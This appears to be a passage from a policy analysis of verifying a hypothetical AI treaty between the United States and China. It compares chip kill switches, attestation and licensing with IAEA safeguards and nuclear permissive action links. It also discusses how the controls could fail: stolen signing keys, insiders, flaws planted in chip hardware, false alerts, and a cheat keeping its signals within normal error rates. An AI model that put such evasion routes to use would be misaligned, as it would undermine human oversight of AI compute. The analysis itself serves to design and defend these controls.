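Even a channel that could only report information would be a serious problem for a deployed weapon. Reporting a location to within 20 miles is fairly harmless for a data centre, but it could reveal most of what the crew of a missile submarine or a mobile air-defence battery is trying to hide. A radio reply may also give away the weapon's position, whatever the message contains. An enemy would learn which units were ready to fight from reports on which software a weapon runs, or from how many weapons respond. Coe and Vaynman's maximum for openness is therefore likely to be very low for deployed weapons.

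A stop function would be worse, and an army might reject it even if it thought misuse unlikely. Suppose the army has 1,000 drones, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of breaking down on a mission. On average it loses ten, and it will almost never lose more than twenty-five. Now suppose the drones never break down, but there is a 1 per cent chance that the enemy can use a switch that stops them all. The average loss is still ten, but it comes from a small chance of losing all 1,000 at once, at a moment the enemy chooses. Commanders can plan for breakdowns by sending a few spare drones, but spares with the same switch would stop as well.

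Giving each side a switch over the other's weapons would not solve this. In a crisis, whichever side used its switch first would disarm the other, so both would have a reason to act early. Hostages in Raub's model work because the giver loses something by cheating. Here a country could lose its defences without cheating, because its rival acted first.

A treaty could exempt military systems and require override channels only in civilian data centres. Armies would find this much easier to accept, but it would leave out some of the machines that rivals fear most. It would also require a way to tell a civilian data centre from one that does military work, which is difficult when both use the same chips and sometimes the same building.

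Armies have accepted built-in stops that nobody else controls. The 1996 protocol on landmines, which binds both the United States and China, requires at least 90 per cent of the anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter to destroy themselves within 30 days. A backup, such as a battery that runs down, must ensure that no more than one in a thousand still works after 120 days. The mechanism sends and receives no signals, so an enemy can't use it to find the mines or switch them off early. A drone could have a similar limit on how long or how far it operates. But the limit would probably be in the drone's software, and the owner could remove it without leaving anything for a treaty inspector to see.

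## IAEA safeguards: verification without a switch

States accept far more foreign scrutiny of their nuclear power stations than of their armies. All but ten have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, most of them under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968. They let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a body in Vienna linked to the United Nations, check that they are keeping the promise. These checks, called safeguards, consist of accounting, inspection and monitoring, and are meant to show that nobody is diverting nuclear material to weapons.

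The IAEA cannot shut down a reactor or stop a centrifuge, so its safeguards show how much verification can achieve without a kill switch. They are also the closest working precedent for attestation, because many of the agency's instruments stay for months in buildings that the inspected state controls.

### Declaring, measuring and sealing

Baker (2023) explains in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that the agency concentrates on uranium and plutonium because getting enough of either is the hardest step in making a bomb. Both are also fairly rare and give off radiation, which makes them unusually easy to track.

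A state first declares its nuclear facilities and how much material each one holds. Inspectors then compare the accounts with the material. They count containers, tip some to judge their weight, use scales and radiation detectors, and send samples to a laboratory. Quick, rough measurements of many containers would reveal a large theft from a few of them. To detect small thefts from many containers, inspectors make precise measurements on a random sample. They also compare the building with its declared floor plan to look for undeclared rooms.

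Even a false declaration is useful, because it gives inspectors specific claims to disprove. Syria told the agency that it had bought large quantities of barite to shield radiotherapy rooms in hospitals, but the shipping papers gave the purpose as acid filtration.

Measuring everything on every visit would take too long, so inspectors close containers with tamper-evident seals and leave cameras running. If the seal is intact and the recordings show nothing unusual, the last count remains valid. The IAEA calls this continuity of knowledge. If a seal breaks or a camera stops, inspectors have to measure again, and they may never learn what happened during the gap.

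### How much, and how soon

The IAEA's safeguards glossary defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount of nuclear material at which the possibility of making a bomb can't be ruled out. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (at least 20 per cent uranium-235). For uranium below 20 per cent, the threshold is 75 kilograms of uranium-235.

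The glossary also estimates how long a state would need to turn each material into the metal parts of a weapon, if it had already built and tested everything else. Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal would take seven to ten days, pure compounds such as oxides one to three weeks, spent reactor fuel one to three months, and low-enriched uranium three to twelve months.

In principle, the agency's time limit for detecting a diversion should roughly match these conversion times, according to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*. In practice, the goal is about one month for material that could go directly into a weapon, three months for plutonium still in spent fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium. For the most sensitive material, the agency aims for a 90 to 95 per cent chance of detection.

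One month is longer than the seven to ten days the glossary gives for metal. Baker also cites critics who think a bomb needs only an eighth to a half of a significant quantity, and that modern enrichment is too fast for the old timetable. Still, the goals let everyone judge whether an inspection plan is good enough.

An AI treaty would need similar goals. In the example of countries A and B, a forbidden training run takes about 6.9 million chip-hours. If A's inspectors came once a month, B would have to divert about 9,600 chips to finish a run between visits, so that would be the significant quantity. With only 5,000 diverted chips, B would need 58 days, and inspectors would have at least one chance to notice that the chips were missing. But if B used all 100,000 declared chips without moving them, the run would take 2.9 days and no chips would be missing. Monthly visits would not catch such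 a run, so treaty designers want chips that report continuously.

### Looking for what nobody declared

For two decades the IAEA checked almost exclusively what states had declared. Iraq exploited this and by the early 1990s had come close to making a weapon, partly in buildings next to those that inspectors were visiting. The agency learned of the programme only after Iraq lost the Gulf War.

In response, the IAEA drew up the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement. A state that accepts it must also report activities that involve no nuclear material, such as making centrifuges. Inspectors can ask to visit almost any location in the country and take environmental samples, for example by wiping a surface with a cloth to pick up uranium particles. More than half of the NPT's non-nuclear-weapon states have accepted the protocol, but many have not.

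The protocol helps inspectors investigate a suspicious site but doesn't help them find one. Baker counts four countries in which the agency investigated sites that proved to be secret nuclear facilities. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, the agency learned of the sites mainly or entirely from national intelligence services. The fourth was Iraq, where inspectors had special powers after the country's defeat. The agency added credibility, since other governments might not have believed one country's spies. An AI treaty would probably need a similar division of labour to find undeclared chips.

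Baker finds no known major failure of ordinary safeguards when combined with the Additional Protocol. That record is encouraging, but it would not include a failure that nobody noticed, and few states are known to have tested the combined system.

### A report instead of a shutdown

When inspectors find something they can't explain, the agency asks the state for information, repeats its measurements or requests a special inspection. If this doesn't settle the matter, the agency's 35-country Board of Governors can report the state to the UN Security Council. The agency can also cut off its technical help, ask for the return of materials it has supplied, and suspend the state's privileges as a member. None of this would deter a government that badly wanted a bomb, and anything stronger, such as sanctions or force, is up to other states.

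The IAEA can report that it is unable to verify a state's compliance without proving that the state is building a weapon. MIRI's draft AI treaty applies the same test to disabling chips, a much more drastic step than issuing a report. Baker notes that in practice the agency seems to save its reports for fairly clear evidence of serious violations. An official would have more reason to hesitate before stopping 100,000 chips than before sending a report.

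The Security Council would be little help in a treaty between the United States and China, because each can veto its resolutions. The two countries also have much less experience of IAEA inspections than the agency's global reach suggests. Both are nuclear-weapon states under the NPT, so the agency checks only selected facilities they have volunteered, and they can withdraw material from safeguards, as Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* notes.

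American and Soviet (later Russian) inspectors examined each other's missiles under treaties such as START. This is a better precedent for inspection between rivals, but China has never joined such a treaty.

### Iran after the cameras

Under its 2015 nuclear deal with the major powers, Iran accepted the Additional Protocol and extra monitoring, which covered the workshops that made its centrifuges. The United States left the deal in 2018. Iran stopped applying the protocol in February 2021, and in June 2022, during a dispute with the IAEA's Board over uranium traces at undeclared sites, it removed 27 of the agency's cameras. Inspectors still visited the enrichment plants, but they could no longer tell how many centrifuges Iran was making. Installing new cameras later would not have shown what the workshops had made in the meantime.

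The agency lost much more in June 2025, when Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating, and inspectors have not returned to the bombed sites, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026). Iran has not said what happened to its highly enriched uranium. Just before the war, the agency estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms enriched to as much as 60 per cent, roughly ten significant quantities. In November 2026 the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, told the Board that the only inspections in the previous quarter had been at the undamaged Bushehr power station.

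More of Iran's nuclear facilities came under attack in the war that began on 28 February 2026. In October, Grossi told the Security Council that Iran was legally obliged to grant access, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). A month later, the IAEA asked Iran to consider "incremental steps", Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* reported.

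Iran says it can't discuss monitoring while under threat of attack, but will resume safeguards when legal and practical conditions allow (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed while it is*, 2026). Its ambassador, Reza Najafi, argued that blaming Iran for the disruption reverses cause and effect (Iranian state broadcaster Press TV, *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026). The United States, Britain, France and Germany reply that there is no technical obstacle to inspections.

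Iran's fear is reasonable despite its legal duty. Inspectors who visited the bombed sites would learn what had survived, and the countries that bombed those sites want that information. Coe and Vaynman described the same conflict between inspection and security in the case of Iraq.

With a remote switch, the IAEA could have stopped Iran's centrifuges and prevented further enrichment, but the switch would not have affected the uranium already in storage. The bombing also stopped the known plants, but inspectors lost access to them as a result. A country that switched off its rival's chips might likewise lose the ability to monitor them, because chips that are off send no reports and the rival would have good reason to expel the country's inspectors.

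### Trusting an instrument in someone else's building

An inspector who reviews a camera's recordings has to trust that the host hasn't altered the camera, the cable or the file. That is harder when the IAEA shares an instrument with the plant's operator, as it sometimes does because automated plants need expensive equipment. *Considerations for Joint Use of Equipment* (Tolk and Zendel, 2009) describes how the agency handles this. Tolk worked at Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, and Zendel at the IAEA.

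Tolk and Zendel assume that the opponent is a national government that knows everything about the equipment except its passwords and secret keys, can probably get a copy to practise on, and has plenty of time. Operators who share equipment with the IAEA often ask why it doesn't trust them. Tolk and Zendel answer that the agency must treat a partner as a potential adversary unless the director general orders otherwise. They add that without proper protection, the agency's only valid answer is "I don't know" when asked whether anyone has ever tampered with its data.

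The agency's main requirements are:

- A tamper-evident enclosure covers the sensor and its cables, and the operator can't open it unless the IAEA is present.
- The equipment cryptographically authenticates its data before anyone has a chance to change them, so inspectors can check which sensor they came from and when.
- The IAEA approves and installs every software update.
- Specialists look for weaknesses in the equipment as the two parties will actually use it.
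- The operator declares its own figures before it sees the shared measurements, because it could otherwise adjust the declaration to take advantage of measurement errors.

Inspectors can also take a protected copy of an operator's data. *An Analysis of Shared-Use Equipment for Safeguards* (Finch, Hamel and colleagues, 2019) describes a Sandia device that copies the signal from an operator's instrument, as near the sensor as possible, and sends inspectors an authenticated version without disturbing the plant. Engineers tested it at Springfields, a British nuclear fuel site. The paper suggests sharing data from cranes at plants that pack spent fuel for burial, since a crane's record of weights and movements could show where each fuel assembly had gone. Finch and colleagues chose this use partly because the data are unlikely to be sensitive, but a data centre's records are much more likely to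 be sensitive.

Attestation authenticates data in much the same way, but an IAEA camera watches a plant, whereas an attesting chip reports on itself and belongs to the suspected state. By the agency's standards, a valid signature from such a chip would not be enough. A would also want a part in designing the chip, control over its firmware updates, and an enclosure that its inspectors could examine. Tolk and Zendel warn that adding authentication to a finished design is expensive and may be impossible, so the millions of AI chips already in use may be hard to retrofit.

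### Assuring the host

The host, meanwhile, worries that the inspectors' equipment is spying on it. In ordinary inspections, the host can escort the inspectors and check what they bring in. These precautions aren't enough for inspecting a nuclear warhead, because the measurements themselves would reveal secrets of its design.

Researchers have therefore developed the information barrier, which Tolk (2007) defines as technology and procedures that keep a host's secrets from inspectors while assuring them that the result is authentic. NORSAR (2012), a Norwegian research institute, explains that the simplest form takes a measurement, compares it with agreed criteria and shows only "pass" or "fail". Britain and Norway began building one together in 2007, according to a UK government paper (2010). An AI chip that revealed only whether a training run had stayed below the cap would do the same job.

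MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012) point out in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* that both sides have to trust the same device. The inspectors may suspect that the host has altered it if the host examines it alone, and the host may suspect a hidden transmitter if the inspectors have it last. *Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware* describes an arrangement in which the host supplies the hardware that handles the secret measurement, the inspectors supply its firmware, and each side provides its own equipment for reading the result. For AI, B could supply the processor and A the program that counts operations.

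This research is promising, but it concerns warheads and is not routine IAEA practice. *An Architectural Approach to Authentication and Certification of Arms Control Equipment* reports that satisfying both sides at once remains difficult after decades of work. Doing so for an AI chip would probably be harder still. Designers can keep a radiation detector simple enough for both sides to understand, but an AI chip has tens of billions of transistors, and its owner wants it to run as fast as possible.

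### Are chips the centrifuges or the uranium?

An AI chip is like a centrifuge in that it can make either a permitted product or a forbidden one, and a training run doesn't use it up. In this analogy, the model's weights correspond to the enriched uranium. But treaty designers usually treat the chip as the uranium, because inspectors can count and label chips.

*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) looks for AI counterparts to 24 of the agency's tools. The agency compares what a state reports with what inspectors find and with outside information such as news, trade data and tips from other states. Krawec thinks AI verification should combine sources in the same way. Krawec discusses three tools in detail, rating the feasibility of a public database of open information about AI as high, voluntary reporting by developers as medium, and a compulsory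 inventory of each data centre's hardware as low.

The inventory is the closest of the three to the core of safeguards. It would list chips, memory, networking equipment and cooling systems, and go confidentially to an international body. Krawec rates it low because no international body has the power to demand it. The ratings are therefore a good guide to what researchers could do before a treaty, but a treaty could create such a body.

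Baker describes how inspectors could check such an inventory. Every chip would have a unique identifier, and inspectors would pick identifiers at random and ask to see the matching chips. If B had secretly removed 5,000 of its 100,000 declared chips, a sample of 45 would have a 90 per cent chance of including a missing one. The sample would miss any chips that B had never declared, as would a test of a switch.

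Baker calculates that even if the world had 2.5 billion relevant chips, inspectors would need to examine only 58,000 to 580,000 a year for a 90 per cent chance of catching a serious violation. Based on this and other rough estimates, Baker expects the direct costs of inspection to be either lower than those of nuclear safeguards or higher by less than a factor of ten.

| Nuclear safeguards | Nearest equivalent for AI | How well it carries over |
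|---|---|---|
| Declared stocks of uranium and plutonium | Register of chips and their locations | Well, since chips can carry serial numbers and few factories make the best ones |
| Counting and weighing | Random checks of serial numbers | Well, but only for whether the chips are there |
| Seals | Seals on racks or chip enclosures | Well for chips in storage; a chip in use can compute behind an intact seal |
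| Cameras and remote monitors | Cameras, power and network meters, attestation | Partly, since a picture of a rack doesn't show what it is computing |
| Material balance | Account of chip-hours | Poorly, since nobody can recount past chip-hours |
| Environmental samples | None known | Not at all |
| Significant quantity | Chips needed to finish a forbidden run before detection | Until chips or training methods improve |

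Baker is cautiously optimistic that, with enough preparation, verifying limits on large training runs would be no harder than some problems nuclear inspectors have already solved. That preparation includes developing secure ways to check chips without exposing secrets. Judging by Ansari's ratings, much of this work is unfinished, so Baker's optimism depends heavily on research that may not succeed.

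### Where the analogy breaks down

Baker knows of no obvious AI equivalent to the telltale particles that uranium enrichment leaves behind. Nuclear accounting is also easier because material doesn't vanish. If an operator removes plutonium in July, inspectors will find less of it in January. After a gap in monitoring, a state that cooperates can at least let inspectors measure everything again. Chip-hours, however, are gone once used, so a three-day gap in the monitoring of B's declared chips could hide an entire forbidden run that no later inspection of the chips would reveal.

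Model weights can also be copied, so a thief has to steal them only once, whereas each bomb takes about 25 kilograms of uranium-235. A state needs weeks or months to turn diverted material into a weapon, which gives the agency some time. But a finished model is ready to use, so A would have to detect a forbidden run before it ended.

AI hardware also ages quickly. Eight kilograms of plutonium were as dangerous in 1970 as they are now, but if new chips were four times as fast, the significant quantity in the example would fall from 9,600 chips to 2,400. Better training methods could also make the cap too high. Rapid aging does help inspectors in one way, because lost chips matter less each year, while Iran's missing uranium will remain usable indefinitely. Baker suggests keeping old chips in monitored storage until they are obsolete, instead of relying on inspectors to confirm that they have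 been destroyed.

Baker also recommends starting with a limited system that can grow. Safeguards developed this way, covering only research reactors at first, then all declared facilities, and finally undeclared ones in states that accepted the Additional Protocol. The protocol came almost thirty years after the NPT, and only after the near-disaster in Iraq. An AI treaty that needed a new agreement for every change would fall behind the chips it was meant to cover, so its inspectors would need the power from the start to update their methods and thresholds.

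## Permissive action links: a lock that was never a treaty tool

The IAEA can count a state's uranium but can't stop anyone from using it. Many American nuclear weapons, by contrast, have a coded lock, called a permissive action link (PAL), that keeps them unusable until someone enters the right code. Writers on AI governance have cited PALs as a precedent for chips that would start a large training run only if several parties agreed. The precedent is weaker than it sounds, because the United States developed PALs to control its own weapons, and no rival has ever used one to check whether Washington was keeping a promise.

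### Why Kennedy wanted locks

In the 1950s the United States feared a massive Soviet armoured invasion of Western Europe, but for political reasons it could not keep a large enough army there to stop one. It relied instead on nuclear weapons, including artillery shells, land mines and anti-aircraft missiles, some of which were held by allied forces. *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography* (Bellovin, 2004) traces the locks to this situation. Bellovin, a computer security researcher then at AT&T, worked from declassified papers and published literature and never had a security clearance, so the paper's history is more reliable than its account of how the locks work.

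American law let only the president authorise the use of these weapons, but Washington did not fully trust all the allies who held them. It saw France as politically unstable, and Greece and Turkey were hostile to each other. The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, reports that President Kennedy wondered whether control of the weapons assigned to allies "actually conformed to law". He and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, stopped sending allies more weapons until plans for locks were under way.

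*Assuring Control of Nuclear Weapons* (Stein and Feaver, 1987) describes PALs as a technological way to prevent any unauthorized use of nuclear weapons, not only by allies. This includes accidents and use by terrorists or by battlefield commanders acting on their own.

Kennedy gave the order on 6 June 1962. The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962) committed the government to buying locks for all nuclear weapons sent to NATO commands, whether American or allied forces held them. Kennedy was acting on advice from his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, who had listed four possible aims, each technically harder than the one before:

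1. stopping one deranged person from using a weapon;
2. meeting the legal and political requirements of American control;
3. preventing unauthorised use by American or allied forces during a crisis or a battle;
4. making a weapon useless to a group or foreign power that seized it by force.

Wiesner thought that existing precautions met the first aim, at least in part, and that the available locks would certainly deter the kind of use described in the third. The fourth required further work on weapons that would destroy themselves if someone tried to bypass the lock. A treaty that put locks in AI chips would start from something like the fourth aim, because a foreign power would have the chips from the first day and never have to return them.

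Wiesner offered the White House five versions of the programme. The smallest would have cost $2.9 million and covered the Jupiter missiles in Turkey and Italy, along with bombs for allied aircraft on alert. Kennedy chose the largest, at $23.4 million, which Wiesner expected to be finished in August 1964. Even this version had no specific lock for the Davy Crockett, a very small nuclear missile. The missile was hard to fit with a lock because of its size and because it might be deployed far forward, where an enemy would have had a good chance of capturing it.

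### What won the generals over

The armed forces strongly opposed the locks. They resented the suggestion that they couldn't be trusted, and they feared that a weapon with a lock might fail when they needed it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that no single device could increase both safety and readiness, and they considered the weapons in Europe safe enough already. Officials changed the name to make the locks more palatable; according to Bellovin, the P in PAL originally stood for "Prohibited".

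Wiesner replied that the locks were too simple to make the weapons less reliable. A weapon would still be useless if the code didn't arrive, but he regarded this as a problem of communication and management. Commanders could keep the code at whatever level of command they liked. If necessary, they could give it to the American officer guarding the weapon, who would then be as ready to use it as before. This made the lock easier to accept, but it also meant that sharing the code could remove the protection without any change to the hardware.

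In Bellovin's account, the generals came to accept the locks for a different reason. NATO could not hold the West German border against a large armoured attack without using small nuclear weapons, and these had to be near the front, where Soviet troops might overrun them in the first days of a war. Locks let the army put the weapons there without giving the Soviets usable bombs. They also made it less likely that a desperate junior officer would fire one without permission.

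So the generals accepted a restriction because it let them do something they wanted. A similar bargain might work for AI chips that the United States sells to countries it doesn't fully trust, since a seller that can lock stolen chips may be willing to export more. It's harder to see what, apart from the treaty itself, a rival would get from accepting a lock on chips it already has.

### Longer than two years

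The U.S. National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (March 1963) gave the programme top priority, but progress was slow. Bellovin reports that some American weapons in Greece or Turkey still had no locks in 1974, ten years after Wiesner's completion date. In 1981, half of all PALs were still mechanical combination locks, which Wiesner had proposed as a stopgap for weapons that could not easily take electromechanical locks.

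More recent PALs take codes of 6 or 12 digits and use separate codes for arming, disarming, testing and changing the codes. If someone enters too many wrong codes, the weapon permanently disables itself. Bellovin concludes that bypassing the early models was difficult but possible, and that bypassing the newest is apparently not possible.

All this took decades, even though one government owned the weapons, designed the locks and needed no foreign country's consent. By comparison, Ansari's estimate of six to eight years or more for the main chip mechanisms doesn't look especially pessimistic. But a lock in every new chip would spread fairly quickly once factories were making it, because data centres replace chips every few years, whereas a nuclear weapon can stay in service for decades.

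### The code of eight zeros

The best-known story about nuclear locks concerns the Minuteman, a long-range missile that the US Air Force keeps in underground silos. In August 1963, officials put off deciding whether to lock it until they had considered a feasibility report (U.S. Department of Defense, *Permissive link for Minuteman*, 1963). The missiles eventually got an electronic control that a crew had to unlock before launching.

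Bruce Blair said that the Minuteman launch code was 00000000 until 1977 and that every crew knew it. According to the National Park Service, he had been a launch officer in the early 1970s, directly responsible for ten missiles and serving as backup for forty more. The Air Force denied his claim in a 2014 document for Congress, stating that a code of eight zeros "has never been used to enable or launch" a Minuteman. It also told Congress that crews in the 1970s, like later crews, had to receive a code before launch.

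Blair (2015) answered by citing the Air Force's manuals. According to the 1973 edition, the code switches would be at 00000000 "under normal conditions", and the launch checklist had no step for entering anything else. After Strategic Air Command, which ran the missiles, replaced the panels in 1977, crews needed a code that would arrive with the launch order. The March 1978 manual included a step for entering it. Blair accused the Air Force of misleading Congress by describing the later procedure as if it had applied throughout the decade.

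The 1973 manual doesn't settle the matter alone, because "normal conditions" might not include a launch. The official history of Strategic Air Command for 1977, which Blair quotes, is better evidence. It records that the command had to end the launch centres' independent ability to launch by "removing the launch enable code" from them. Until then, the crews had the code with them, whatever its digits were, which is the most important part of Blair's claim. The Air Force's denial, at least as Blair quotes it, does not address the official history.

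The command made the change as part of a plan to save money by employing fewer crews. Those crews would have to go on duty more often, so the command decided to let one of the two people on a shift sleep. Because a safety rule required two qualified people to watch each other whenever they were near the weapons or their controls, the command needed a working lock for when one of them was asleep.

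In a mailing-list post of June 2004, Bellovin objected that the Minuteman control was not a PAL. A PAL is part of the weapon and sits behind its tamper-resistant barrier, while the Minuteman system controlled the missile that carried the weapon. The zeros are therefore poor evidence of how anyone managed the locks in Europe. The zeros did not surprise Bellovin, since the Pentagon was very worried that a malfunction would prevent it from using its weapons. He also argued that PALs were meant to deal with physical capture and had nothing to do with American launch officers. He is probably right about their main purpose, but Wiesner's third aim included preventing unauthorised use by American troops.

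An AI treaty could have the same weakness as the missile's lock. Suppose country B promised that all its AI chips would need an operating licence from its own regulator. Country A might take some of the chips apart and confirm that they stopped without a licence. But examining the chips couldn't show whether the regulator's officials were checking anything or simply renewing every licence, much as Strategic Air Command left the code with the crews.

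### An offer to Moscow and a request from Beijing

Bellovin reports that the United States offered PAL technology to the Soviet Union in 1971, and that the Soviets declined because they preferred "people watching people who watched still other people". Their system divided control among the armed forces, the KGB and a political officer.

Bellovin cites no document for the offer, and a treaty from the same year does not confirm it. In the U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (1971), which the two countries signed on 30 September, each undertook to maintain and improve, "as it deems necessary", its own arrangements against accidental or unauthorised use. The text does not mention PALs, and its wording is as consistent with no offer having been made as with one having been refused.

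Even if Bellovin is right, Washington offered the Soviets only the technology. They would presumably have chosen their own codes, so Washington would have gained no power over Soviet weapons.

The evidence about China is a little better. Bellovin says that China asked for the technology in the 1990s. *No PALs For Paks* (Lewis 2007) quotes a *New York Times* report that the Clinton administration decided early in that decade not to share it with China, because officials feared that it would reveal too much about American weapons. The report supports the claim that the United States refused, but the quoted passage doesn't say who first raised the idea, so the claim that China asked still depends on Bellovin.

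According to the same report, American officials debated sharing PALs with Pakistan after its first nuclear tests in 1998 and again after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Many of the government's nuclear experts were in favour because they considered Pakistan's arsenal among the most vulnerable to terrorists. Officials at the State Department and elsewhere ruled that sharing them would violate the Non-Proliferation Treaty and American law, and the administration decided against it. Pakistan was also wary, because it suspected that American technology in its warheads might hide a "kill switch" that would let Washington turn them off.

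The United States feared that sharing the lock would give away secrets, and Pakistan feared that the United States would keep control of it. Both had these fears even though the Americans who favoured sharing it wanted Pakistan to have better control over its own weapons. In 2025, Chinese regulators had suspicions much like Pakistan's about Nvidia's chips, and a treaty that actually gave a foreign power a switch would confirm them.

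One way round this is to share the principle and let each country build its own lock. Lewis recalls that after a military coup in Pakistan in 1999, a colleague argued for declassifying basic information about PALs. The recipient would not have to trust a foreign device, and the supplier could choose what to reveal. This approach would work well for AI if the aim were to help China control its own systems. It would do much less for a treaty, because Washington would have little reason to believe that a lock worked if China had designed, built and installed it.

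### Several signatures, several governments

The AI proposal that borrows from PALs is joint approval of training runs by cryptographic signature, which Ansari rated speculative. A PAL needs only a code to open, and Wiesner pointed out that a single officer could hold the code. Supporters of the comparison describe PALs as locks that need several authorised people to open them, but the American practice of using pairs of people was a rule for crews, not a feature of the lock.

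There is also no sign that PALs in service use the kind of signature that joint approval would need. A retired chief cryptographer of the National Security Agency said that Kennedy's order was the basis for the agency's invention of public key cryptography in the 1960s. Bellovin looked for proof and found nothing conclusive. In the late 1980s, engineers built a prototype PAL that used public keys, but the government never deployed it.

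The Soviet arrangement of soldiers, KGB officers and political officers was closer to joint approval, although it used people instead of coded locks. But they all worked for the same government and wanted it to win any war it fought, whereas the signatories to an AI treaty would be rivals. Each might refuse to approve the other's training run because it was dangerous, or simply because it was useful to the other.

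NATO is a better parallel, and the closest PALs came to international control. When an allied squadron had the aircraft and an American officer had the code, neither could use the bomb alone. But the bomb belonged to the United States, which was helping to defend the ally, and the ally lost nothing by accepting a locked bomb because it would otherwise have had none. In a treaty, B would give A power over machines B had bought or built for its own use. The NATO arrangement is therefore a better model for American chips in friendly countries than for Chinese chips in China.

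A PAL also works before anyone uses the weapon. It isn't designed to recall a missile in flight, whereas a kill switch has to interrupt something already under way. Joint approval and operating licences are more like PALs, because the machine stays off until it receives permission. Everyone hopes a nuclear weapon will never be used, so keeping it locked in peacetime does almost no harm. But a data centre is useful only while its chips are running, so each mistaken refusal would interrupt somebody's work.

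The comparison is weakest on verification. Moscow could not learn from a PAL how many weapons the United States had, where they were or who knew the codes. The Soviets were extremely afraid of German access to nuclear weapons, so they had good reason to want American locks on the weapons in West Germany. But they could not check the locks and had to rely on what Washington told them or what their spies could learn.

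### A path that every use must take

Bellovin advises computer security engineers to find the "One True Mandatory Path" and block it. In a nuclear weapon, the lock has to interrupt something that every weapon of that class needs to work. It also has to be self-contained, and it should not hold the code that opens it, so that no one can learn the code by taking the lock apart.

The thousands of small locks in Petrie's chip design follow the same principle, but the principle is much harder to apply to a whole country's AI programme. The United States made all its own nuclear weapons and knew which ones still needed locks. Under a treaty, A couldn't be sure of finding all of B's chips. Each chip has a mandatory path through it, but a government can avoid that path by using other chips.

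The 1971 agreement may be a more useful precedent because it let each side choose how to control its own weapons. If an accident or unauthorised act might lead to a nuclear detonation and create a risk of war, the weapon's owner had to notify the other country immediately and make every effort to make the weapon harmless or destroy it. The two countries would send urgent messages over the hotline between Washington and Moscow. The agreement did not provide for inspections, but each country had its own reasons to comply because neither wanted an accidental war.

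Under the 1971 agreement, Moscow could have officers watch other officers, and Washington could use coded locks. If the United States and China used their incident channel to report escaped AI models, each could likewise choose its own switches and keep its own keys.

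## Security: what happens if someone else gets the channel

Someone has to guard the keys to a country's AI chips, whether the country keeps them or shares them with a rival. The usual security objection to override channels is that an enemy who captured one able to stop many chips at once could disable a country's computing. Today the enemy would have to attack many data centres, each with its own defences, but with a shared channel one successful attack would be enough.

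The direct cost might be small. If someone stopped country B's 100,000 declared chips for a day, B would lose 2.4 million chip-hours, worth $4.8 million at an invented price of $2 each. The serious damage would be to whatever depended on the chips, such as hospitals, banks or air defence. The objection therefore gets stronger as a country relies more on AI, and a channel that seemed safe enough when the treaty was signed might not seem so ten years later.

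B would also have to work out who was responsible. If the treaty let country A stop B's chips, B would naturally suspect A, so a third country or a criminal gang could start a crisis between them. (A might also misuse its lawful power to put pressure on B, but that is a question of sovereignty and not of capture.)

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, by Aidan O'Gara, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues, broadly favours such mechanisms but accepts the objection. It says that a monitoring agency's power to see and control AI work would probably attract attackers, even if the agency never abused that power. Intruders might use the reporting side to steal secrets or the enforcement side to disrupt legitimate work.

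### Four ways to lose control

The effect of a stolen signing key depends on the design. If chips obey a signed order to stop, a thief with the key can stop them. If chips need an operating licence, the thief can issue licences, which lets locked chips run but doesn't stop any. To stop licensed chips, an attacker would have to prevent renewals from being issued or delivered. Licences are safer than stop orders if the main fear is a mass shutdown, but worse if it is secret cheating, because B could run its chips while A still believed they were locked. In Petrie's design, the public key used to check licences is part of the chip's wiring. This prevents tampering, but after a theft the authority couldn't replace the key without replacing the chips.

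An insider at the licensing authority could copy a key or block renewals without having to break in. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* also warns that an employee of the manufacturer could help produce altered firmware that chips would accept as genuine. Both the chips' reports and their locks would then be unreliable. Screening staff would be harder than usual under a treaty between rivals, since an employee might regard betraying the authority as a patriotic duty.

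A flaw in the mechanism can do as much damage as a stolen key, because every chip of the same design has it. Ansari notes that researchers have repeatedly found weaknesses in Intel's SGX, a protected area inside ordinary processors. An update can often fix a flaw in firmware, but a flaw in the circuits may last as long as the chip. A state might also plant a flaw during design, packaging or manufacture. Ansari considers this the most serious threat from states, because it could affect a whole production run, whereas altering thousands of finished chips one at a time would be impractical.

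An attacker can also use false reports to trick the rightful holder into using the switch, without capturing it. CSIS points out that the largest cloud companies rarely run all their chips at once, so a missing signal isn't reliable evidence of smuggling or tampering. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that when a slow reply leaves a chip's location uncertain, a regulator could assume the worst. That rule is sensible if it leads to an inspection, but if it triggers an automatic shutdown, anyone who can make honest chips look suspicious can get them shut down.

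Ordinary faults could have the same effect. If each of B's declared chips gave one false alert every ten years on average, A would receive about 27 a day. B could not tolerate a treaty that stopped chips at the first alert, so the rules would have to allow for a normal rate of error, and a careful cheat could try to keep its alerts within that rate.

### Nvidia's case against kill switches

Nvidia has made the objection most prominently. China's internet regulator summoned the company in July 2025 over alleged "backdoor" risks in its H20 chip, a few weeks after Washington reversed a restriction on selling the chip there. Nvidia replied in August with a blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. Its author was David Reber Jr., the company's chief security officer and a former US government cybersecurity official, according to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China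 summons over alleged backdoors* (2025).

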